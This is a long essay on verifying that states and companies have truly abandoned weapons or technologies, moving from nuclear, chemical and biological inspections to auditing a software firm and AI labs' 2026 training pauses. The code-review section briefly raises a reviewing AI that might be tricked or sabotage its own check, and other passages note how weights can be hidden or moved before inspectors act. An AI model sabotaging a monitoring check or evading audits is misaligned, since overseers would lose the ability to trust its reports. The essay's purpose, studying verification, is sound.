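Suppose a store opens the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should hold 530 kg, but the inspectors find 522. Every weighing has some error, so the 8 kg shortfall may not be real. If the combined error has a standard deviation of 5 kg, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least this large about one time in 18. Inspectors who accept only a 1% chance of a false alarm would not raise an alarm until about 12 kg was missing. Somebody could therefore take a few kilograms unnoticed, which is one reason inspectors don't rely on arithmetic alone.

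Inspectors also interview people. A retired operator may remember a long shutdown that explains a plant's low output, and two engineers questioned separately may disagree about which building they worked in. Short-notice visits give a state less time to hide or remove evidence. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the agency's access, inspectors can enter many places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They continue monitoring with cameras, seals and repeat visits after the weapons are gone, because the people who built them still know how to make them. If inspectors find a discrepancy at any stage, they ask the state for an explanation or a corrected declaration.

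### South Africa's uranium records

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before any inspector arrived. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990, engineers melted down the uranium parts, and the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), who had all worked in the IAEA's inspection department, write in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* that the agency's member states asked it in September 1991 to verify that the country's nuclear inventory was complete. The first team went in November. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the inventory did not refer to a weapons programme, and de Klerk disclosed one only in March 1993, so for 16 months the inspectors were checking a stock of bomb-grade uranium without an official account of its purpose.

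After the announcement, the IAEA added nuclear weapons experts to the team and asked it to assess whether the programme had ended. *South Africa* (2023), an archived briefing from the time of those inspections, puts the number of devices at six, while von Baeckmann and colleagues put it at seven. The two counts are consistent, because South Africa had finished six and was still working on the seventh.

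The government also said it had destroyed the programme's drawings and computer software. Nobody could confirm that the last copy was gone. This mattered less than it might have, because a bomb design is useless without the uranium, and inspectors can reconstruct how much uranium a country has made. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which about 0.711% is the isotope uranium-235, and separates it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so

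uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + in the waste + in losses

The inspectors worked from operating and accounting records made while the plants were running, and compared the results with the material in storage. Von Baeckmann and colleagues note that the inspectors needed extensive help from the South African authorities to get into closed plants and operating archives.

At first the figures for the pilot plant that had made the bomb material did not balance. Such a gap could mean a hidden stock, but a small error in measuring the waste could also cause it. For example, a plant might process 400 tonnes of natural uranium, nearly all of which becomes waste. If the records put the waste at 0.48% uranium-235 and the true figure was 0.50%, about 80 kg of uranium-235 would seem to be missing. That is more than three times the 25 kg at which the IAEA no longer rules out a bomb.

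In September 1993, after more work on the plant's history, the agency reported that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. It had also traced the uranium sent to the weapons makers and concluded that all of it had come back. The agency did not conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use, eight years after the country had accepted the Additional Protocol and 19 years after the first inspection.

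South Africa was unusually willing to be inspected. According to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), it invited the IAEA to every site associated with its nuclear weapons programme. South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* points out that only the end of the nuclear programme was internationally verified. The country's reputation as a model of disarmament is therefore based on only one of its three programmes.

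### Iraq's undocumented destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some of what it had and secretly destroyed much of the rest that summer, which it admitted only in March 1992. It also denied until 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. By then the inspectors had good reason to demand proof of everything Iraq told them.

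Iraq had little proof of what had happened to its chemical and biological weapons. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document indicated Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had also declared 8,500 litres of anthrax, which it said it had destroyed in 1991, and it now offered to measure what remained in the soil at the dump site. Blix replied that even a good measurement would not show how much Iraq had originally made.

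Blix called such quantities unaccounted for and warned the Council not to assume that they existed. The American and British governments were much more certain that Iraq had these weapons, and the threat from them was their main stated reason for invading that March (RFE/RL, *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded*, 2004). Charles Duelfer, who led the search after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction in 1991 and had no stockpiles. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to find out how American intelligence had been so mistaken, judged that the intelligence had been right about almost nothing except that Iraq had missiles exceeding the UN's range limit.

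Missing records are evidence of a hidden stockpile only if a state that had destroyed its weapons would probably have kept better records. Suppose 90% of states that hid weapons, and 60% of those that destroyed them in secret, could not produce records of destruction. If a state had no such records, an inspector who put the probability that it was hiding weapons at 30% should raise that estimate to only about 39%. Analysts who took the gaps in Iraq's accounts as a sign of guilt probably overestimated how well Iraq would have documented the destruction of its weapons.

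They also knew that Saddam Hussein wanted such weapons. PBS (2004) reports that Duelfer found he both wanted and intended to acquire them. But a government can intend to restart a programme someday and still have stopped it, as Iraq had. Larkfield would put itself in a similar position if it wiped its servers over a weekend and called an auditor on Monday.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union, by contrast, promised to end its biological weapons programme and then expanded it. It was among the first members of the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975 that bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but provides for no inspections. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other medical products but did much of its work on weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

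The laboratories hid this work well because their equipment was dual-use, meaning it had both peaceful and military uses. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. A researcher may expose animals to an airborne germ to test a treatment, or to find out how well the germ kills. An inspector walking through the building might see only equipment that a pharmaceutical company would own. The programme didn't need large stocks either, since a plant could keep a few vials of a strain in a freezer and grow tonnes of it in wartime.

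The outside world got an early clue from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. When the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues were able to investigate in the 1990s, they mapped where the victims had been in the days before falling ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

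Outsiders learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four of the institutes. They saw chambers for testing airborne germs and laboratories that seemed too large for medical research, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. The visitors left more suspicious, but they probably could not have proved much if Pasechnik had not revealed what to look for. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty. That same year Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States and described the programme in detail.

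Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit one another's civilian biological sites. The visits took place in 1993 and 1994 and then stopped, before foreigners had seen Russia's main military laboratories. Russian visitors had also become suspicious of American pharmaceutical plants. Their suspicions may have been sincere, since anyone looking for a weapons programme in a dual-use plant can find something that would fit one. Such visits are therefore prone to produce false accusations as well as false assurance.

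### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, dealt successfully with everything that Bashar al-Assad's government declared. Its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and that none of the declared chemicals shipped abroad in 2014 remain.

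But the declaration was incomplete. In 2017, three years after its declared stock had left the country, the Syrian government attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues with the declaration, such as signs of undeclared agents and munitions, and by May 2026 it had resolved seven of them.

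Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities gave the inspectors access. According to the OPCW, more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. If all of them were, Syria originally declared only about a fifth of the relevant sites. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four might need to be declared. At that rate, there might be another 15 or so among the remaining sites, although the inspectors probably started with the most suspicious ones.

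The inspectors found chemical warfare agents in buried, deteriorating barrels and received dozens of boxes of documents. Somebody removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that the authorities had already reported, before the inspectors arrived. The Syrian army opened an investigation into the removal.

In early May the inspectors reached several undeclared sites they considered a high priority. The National (2026) quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, as saying Syrian teams working with the inspectors had located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, as well as ingredients for sarin. Searches at three locations also turned up equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons.

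Syria then went through the inspection cycle again, this time more candidly. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the steps at a September meeting of the Security Council (transcript in United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors checked that the stocks matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

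Work to find and destroy Syria's chemical weapons continues. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reports that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is more production or weapons equipment. Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reports that on 26 November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile. Both articles come from Syria's state news agency, but they describe work that the OPCW verified.

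The inspectors had raised many of these doubts while Assad was in power, but could not settle them until a government with no reason to protect Assad's secrets opened the sites and archives. A verifier should also be careful about what it infers from official status. In July 2026 the OPCW's governing council recognised Syria's cooperation by restoring the treaty rights it had lost in 2021, even though inspectors were still finding undeclared material.

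### How Norway's pension fund readmits arms makers

Companies also renounce weapons, and Norway's government pension fund has to decide whether to believe them. The fund invests the country's oil revenue and excludes companies that make certain weapons, including landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The fund's advisory Council on Ethics can recommend readmitting a company, and the central bank, Norges Bank, decides.

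| Company | Reason and year of exclusion | Advice to readmit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Technologies Engineering | Landmines, 2002 | 2015 | Statement on its website and an email |
| Raytheon | Cluster munitions, 2005 | 2016 | Confirmation from the company |
| Hanwha | Cluster munitions, 2007 | 2021 | Production had ceased after a sale |
| Korea Line | Scrapping ships on beaches, 2018 | 2026 | No such disposals since 2020 |

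The evidence is weak by an arms inspector's standards. According to the Singapore recommendation, reprinted in a blog post (Backer, 2016), the Council read the company's public statement that it was not in the business of designing, producing or selling landmines, then received an email confirming that this applied to all its subsidiaries. The recommendation mentions no factory visit or outside auditor. Norges Bank similarly reports that Raytheon had confirmed that it no longer had any activities associated with producing cluster munitions.

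The fund can check lightly partly because a listed company takes a legal risk if it lies to investors in writing, and because weapons need buyers, some of whom publish their budgets. The fund also loses little if it is wrong, because it can sell the shares again. Larry Backer, who runs the blog, still thought in 2016 that the fund should consider conditional readmission, under which a company might have to file reports or certify, with evidence, that it was complying. Such conditions would have cost little and made a restart easier to notice.

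Hanwha's exit was easier to confirm, but the capability passed to another company. The Council on Ethics (2021) recommended readmission because Hanwha had stopped producing cluster munitions. According to Park's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*, Hanwha had moved the business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry, and sold 78% of the shares to a company set up mainly by the employees moving with the business. The other shares were to go to those employees as part of their compensation.

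Another Norwegian investor, KLP, readmitted Hanwha in 2025, citing the sale and Hanwha's statement that it planned never to return to the business (KLP 2025). Both investors were right that Hanwha had stopped, but the people who knew how to make the weapons had changed employers. Someone checking Larkfield should therefore ask whether it shut down its face-matching team or sold it.

The case of Korea Line, a shipping company, suggests that a verifier can sometimes judge that a company has stopped a practice without any assurance from the company. The Council on Ethics notes in its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Korea Line Corp. from the GPFG* (2026) that the company had never answered its enquiries or announced a new policy. The Council had proposed a four-year exclusion period, and more than four years had passed since the company last sent a ship for scrapping in Bangladesh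 or Pakistan. Finding no more ships is decent evidence because a large ship on a beach is hard to hide. Four years without news would be much weaker evidence that a company had stopped producing landmines, which are easier to hide.

Exclusion also does not show that a company still makes the weapon it was first barred for. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a decision on companies that had stopped producing cluster munitions but stayed excluded because they made key components for nuclear weapons.

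The rules for excluding companies from Norway's oil fund are changing. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, interim guidelines have ended the Council's role in advising on exclusions, although it can still recommend readmission. In October 2026 a state commission proposed letting the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. The government will consider the proposal after a consultation, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). If it agrees, some arms makers could come off the exclusion list without having stopped any of their weapons work.

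### Managed access

Even an innocent state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out of a room, such as protecting military secrets or a manufacturer's recipes. Managed access rules let inspectors check what they need to while the state hides the rest. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have samples tested only for banned chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concerns some other way.

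The inspected state can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings to enter. If five of a site's 50 buildings hold weapons work and the inspectors pick ten at random, they have about a 69% chance of entering at least one of the five. If only one building holds weapons work, the chance is 20%. This arrangement protects most of the state's secrets, but the state cannot know in advance which buildings to clean up.

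Technical devices can further limit what inspectors learn. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. The instrument measured the radiation but showed the inspectors only pass or fail. Both sides had to trust the instrument, which is difficult because the owner worries that it reveals too much and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged it to pass.

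### The unused right to a challenge inspection

Because declarations may be incomplete, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority and within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team arrives. It can then negotiate over what the inspectors see, but must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

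No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even in Syria, where several governments openly accused Assad of hiding weapons. Inspectors there relied instead on negotiated visits and fact-finding missions. A request would amount to a public accusation and might invite one in return. It could also backfire if the inspectors found nothing. Suppose the accuser is 70% sure that a site hides weapons, and an inspection has a 40% chance of finding them if they are there. After a clean result, the accuser should still be about 58% sure, but the accused state would announce that inspectors had cleared it.

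The right may deter cheating just by existing, though probably less than it once did, because nobody has used it in 29 years. The IAEA used a comparable power in February 1993, when it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea after its measurements suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it declared. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The refusal increased suspicion but left the amount of plutonium unknown.

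A company and its auditor could avoid some of this by agreeing on a fixed number of surprise visits a year, on dates chosen at random, so that a visit would not imply an accusation.

### Inspecting a software firm

Arms inspectors' methods for dealing with people and paperwork should also work in a software firm, where interviews would be easier. An auditor could probably speak to all 40 of Larkfield's engineers in a fortnight, whereas no inspectorate can interview everyone who worked in a national weapons programme.

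The uranium calculation doesn't work for software, because it depends on hidden uranium being missing from somewhere else. If an engineer copies Larkfield's weights to a memory stick, an inventory of the company's files will show nothing missing. Software also leaves little physical trace. Inspectors in Syria could still identify a chemical agent in barrels that had decayed underground, but a properly overwritten drive looks much the same whatever it once held. Computers do keep logs of what people copy, but the company usually controls them.

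The Soviet biological programme is a closer parallel to a renounced AI capability than South Africa's bombs are. The Soviets could restart production from a few vials in a freezer, using equipment that also had peaceful uses. A company could likewise restart from a small file of weights on an ordinary server, so outsiders might need an insider like Pasechnik to tell them what the server was doing.

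Managed access would also need new rules. A chemical company can log off its computers during an inspection because the inspectors came to see its reactors, but at Larkfield the auditor needs to inspect the computers themselves. The auditor could instead write a program that searches every machine and reports only whether it found face-matching code, and Larkfield could confirm before running it that it reveals nothing else. Like the plutonium instrument, this method has the weakness that both sides have to trust the program and the machines that run it.

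Short-notice inspections also help less with AI models than with weapons. Nobody can move a chemical plant in 12 hours, but a company can send a 200-megabyte model across a fast office network in about two seconds. A surprise visit to Larkfield would achieve little unless the auditor could first freeze the company's logs and block outgoing transfers. For the largest AI models, the nearest equivalent of uranium is the chips needed to train them, because a company cannot copy chips and an inspector can count them.

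## Insiders, resident auditors and sworn statements

If Larkfield is secretly still developing face matching, some of its engineers know. They could tell outsiders about work that no tender or product test would reveal, as Vladimir Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological programme. Outsiders can wait for someone to come forward, question the staff, station their own people in the office, or ask employees to sign statements that carry a penalty if false.

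*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check that nobody is doing banned AI research, and many of them depend on insiders. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind a ban under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The banned research can be very hard to detect from computer use. He cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two large language models took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Researchers are easier to track, because probably only tens of thousands of people in the world can advance the most capable AI.

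Scher sorts the measures into four groups. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for watching known organisations that could do the banned work, five for monitoring chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group he ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against drawbacks such as lost privacy. The first two groups both apply to Larkfield, since it is a known company that may be hiding a project.

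| Arrangement | Scher's rank | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | 1st of 8 for covert projects | A safe channel, legal protection, preferably a reward |
| Interviews | 4th of 8 for covert projects | Staff who can talk freely |
| Automated code review | 1st of 12 for known organisations | Proof that all the code goes through it |
| Resident auditors | 2nd of 12 for known organisations | Daily access that the company cannot withdraw |
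| Statements signed by several employees | 6th of 12 for known organisations | Signatories who would know, and a penalty for lying |
| Preserved records | 10th of 12 for known organisations | Logs that the company cannot rewrite |

Some of Scher's other measures, such as intercepting messages and searching buildings under a warrant, are available only to governments. A newspaper or a worried customer has to rely on what the company or its employees are willing to share.

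### Whistleblowers

An employee who wants to report hidden work needs a channel the employer can't watch and protection against dismissal or a lawsuit. Scher also proposes financial rewards, modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people who expose a state's secret project, he suggests asylum that extends to their families. He also favours whistleblowing because it intrudes on almost nobody's privacy and governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly, whereas much of the technology for monitoring chips still needs research.

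The chance that someone speaks up depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each engineer who knows about Larkfield's hidden project has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If all 40 engineers know, the chance of at least one report is about 55%, and a year without one lowers a 30% suspicion that the project exists to about 16%. If only five know, the chance of a report is about 10%, and a year without one hardly changes the suspicion. A reward that raised each engineer's chance of reporting to 10% would increase the chance of a report from the group of five to about 41%. The real chances are probably lower, because engineers who share a manager and own company shares are likely to stay silent for the same reasons.

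The number of people who know about a project may also fall. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps eventually all of it. A project that takes five engineers today might then take one, which would leave only one person able to report it.

The SEC pays whistleblowers out of penalties, so it can reward them only when someone has broken a law. Scher assumes that an agreement would make the banned research illegal, and he guesses that this alone would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Larkfield's engineers would normally break no law by working on face matching after the company promised to stop. A colleague who reported them would be exposing a lie, and possibly a deceptive business practice, but might have no fine to share in and less legal protection.

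Employers can also discourage reports by contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree not to criticise the company, and threatened them with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after reporters published them. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

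The letter set four conditions for AI companies. Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They should give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and let them discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets. The fourth condition, the hardest for a company to accept, forbids retaliation against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. In practice, the employee would usually decide whether those channels had failed.

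California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers may not punish a protected employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

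The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It offers no reward and does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. An engineer who noticed that a "paused" training run was still going might therefore have to rely on California's older law, which protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency. Larkfield falls outside SB 53 because a face-matching model takes far less computation than the models the law covers. The law may also change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that Washington is debating whether federal law should override the states' AI laws.

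In the EU, the AI Office has run an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act since November 2025.

### Interviews and resident auditors

A verifier who can question employees doesn't have to wait for one to come forward. Scher proposes asking high-risk researchers whether they have done banned work since the ban began, perhaps with an official from their own country present to guard against misconduct. At Larkfield, the engineers would probably say less with a manager in the room, so the auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them alone.

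Scher would also fund research into lie detection, but ranks it seventh of the eight measures against covert projects. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, it would flag about four of Larkfield's 40 engineers even if the company had stopped. Scher argues that a weak signal can still justify a closer look, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats a flag as proof.

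Resident auditors can notice things that nobody would think to ask about. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests the same for organisations that could do banned AI research. A resident auditor at Larkfield might see that four engineers never attend the meetings of any declared project. This would help show whether the company has declared all its projects, which is the weak point of most checks. A resident auditor is not much help, however, if the engineers work for a contractor in another city.

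Federal law gives resident nuclear inspectors access to the plant, and its owner can't remove them. An auditor who stays only while the company allows it, by contrast, has a reason to avoid awkward questions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also normally moves inspectors to another site after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch.

### Code review and preserved records

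One auditor can't read everything that a large company's engineers write, so Scher ranks AI-assisted code review above resident auditors. An AI system would screen all code, and perhaps experiment logs and research documents, but report only possible breaches, such as a new training algorithm. Because it could work out what code does, it might recognise face matching even if Larkfield's engineers had renamed it "visitor analytics".

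Scher points out that inspectors would have to confirm both that the right review happens every time and that the reviewing AI is competent, hard to trick and not sabotaging the check. False alarms would add to inspectors' work. If Larkfield's engineers made 500 changes a week and the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, an inspector would have five to look into. At the same error rate, a large AI developer with 50,000 changes a week would produce 500.

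The review also misses code that an engineer runs on a private laptop. Scher proposes monitoring software on work devices and, if that is not enough, secure rooms where staff may not bring their own phones and computers. He ranks the secure rooms last of the twelve measures for known organisations. Such rooms might suit a treaty on superintelligence, but they would be excessive for a company that stopped selling software to shops. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of these tools for surveillance or political repression.

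Preserved records are much less intrusive. The company keeps its meeting notes, code changes and logs of computer use, and hands over whatever inspectors ask for. Inspectors can compare these with what they can observe themselves, such as the company's released products. Scher thinks companies would be more willing to do this than to accept resident auditors, but that it provides weaker evidence. For a single company, records should probably rank higher than tenth, because interviewers and auditors need something to check answers against, and because inspectors can use records to settle a question after the event.

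The company must not be able to rewrite its records. Scher mentions one solution, a cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code. In a simple version, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, and the company gives the verifier the latest hash every week. If the company later alters an old entry, the hashes that follow change and no longer match the verifier's copies. The ledger doesn't reveal work that nobody entered in it.

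### Statements that carry a penalty

An attestation is a signed statement that something did or did not happen. The deletion certificates in the Cambridge Analytica case were weak partly because one person could sign honestly without knowing what colleagues had kept. Scher suggests periodically asking several independent employees, for instance five or more from different divisions, to sign statements that no banned research is active or planned. He notes that this is cheap but would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

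The strength of sworn statements as evidence depends heavily on who picks the signatories. Suppose four of Larkfield's 40 engineers work on a hidden project. If the auditor chooses five engineers at random, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them knows about it. If half of those who know would refuse to sign a false statement, the chance of at least one refusal is about 23%. An auditor who initially saw a 30% chance of a hidden project would then lower that estimate to about 25% if all five signed. If Larkfield chooses the signatories, it can pick five who don't know about the project, so their signatures provide almost no evidence.

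Outside evaluators of AI companies already use written assurances. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assurances but could not publish the answers. At the time, METR expected its methods to fail against a developer who tried to game the review.

A signature is more informative when signing a false statement carries a penalty, because a dishonest signatory then has more to lose than an honest one. Scher's precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company to personally certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful. Many executives therefore ask the managers below them to sign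 as well. No comparable law requires anyone to certify that a company has given up a technology.

SB 53 comes closest for AI. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is little money for a company that trains such models. A false claim to have delayed training for safety reasons would probably count as a statement about managing catastrophic risk, but a false claim to have stopped developing facial recognition would not.

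Larger penalties may come from securities law. According to Lotz, Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, less than two weeks before it announced a training delay. If a listed company lies about something that matters to its value, investors can sue, the SEC can fine it, and an employee who reports the lie may qualify for a reward. An employee who owns many shares might still lose more from a fall in the share price than they would gain from the reward.

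### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced pauses in 2026. As with a renunciation, the question is whether the company has stopped, but outsiders have only days or weeks to find out, and the company openly plans to start again.

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that it would last two weeks and cover some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts its weights towards what scored well. Other reinforcement learning and every other kind of training could continue.

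The next pause was broader. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A pause worded that way would still have allowed work on less capable models. OpenAI has since removed live internet access from frontier training and introduced a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If that system logs which jobs it stopped and when they resumed, an auditor could use the log to check a future pause.

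Anthropic's announcement followed on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, presents a delay to the next model as part of a plan to slow down without stopping. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

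Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all research and development. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that customers can still use the current models and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment.

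Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research into making later models more capable. Lotz lists paused model launches among the company's voluntary steps.

| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | Public confirmation from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Other training | Apparently none |
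| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Apparently none |
| Anthropic, model launches | Release of new frontier models | Research and internal use | Customers can see whether a new model appears |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Current products, other research | Apparently none so far |
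| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Using a new frontier model for capabilities research | Other uses of the model | Apparently none so far |

Amodei's delay is harder to confirm than a plain stop, because it depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. An outsider who found no pretraining in December would not know whether the company had planned to start in November, or whether it was waiting for chips. Planning documents from before the decision would help settle this. The outsider would also need to know what counts as pretraining, since developers usually do small trial runs before the main one.

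The staff transfers are easier to check. An auditor could choose ten of the 100 or so employees, ask what they were doing in October and what they do now, and compare their answers with their recent code. The transfers are also expensive for Anthropic, a point a commenter on StanislavKrym's post made about several of the steps in the essay. A company that only wanted good publicity would be less likely to give up the work of 100 skilled people, so confirming the transfers would make the rest of the account more believable.

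Both of OpenAI's pauses probably ended before an outside team could have negotiated access. The September pause lasted 11 days. Only someone already inside the company could have observed it as it happened, and anyone else would have to rely on records.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Two months before the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called this the key to verifying any promise about pace. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

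Anthropic announced its first such partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic also works with the evaluator SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks. It also reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

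METR had already worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

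This assessment suggests that evaluators who can see data on training and question staff for 11 weeks, as these could, should have little trouble finding out whether a large pretraining run has begun, unless the company is actively deceiving them. It did not confirm the pretraining delay, which Anthropic announced a month later.

#### Money and authority

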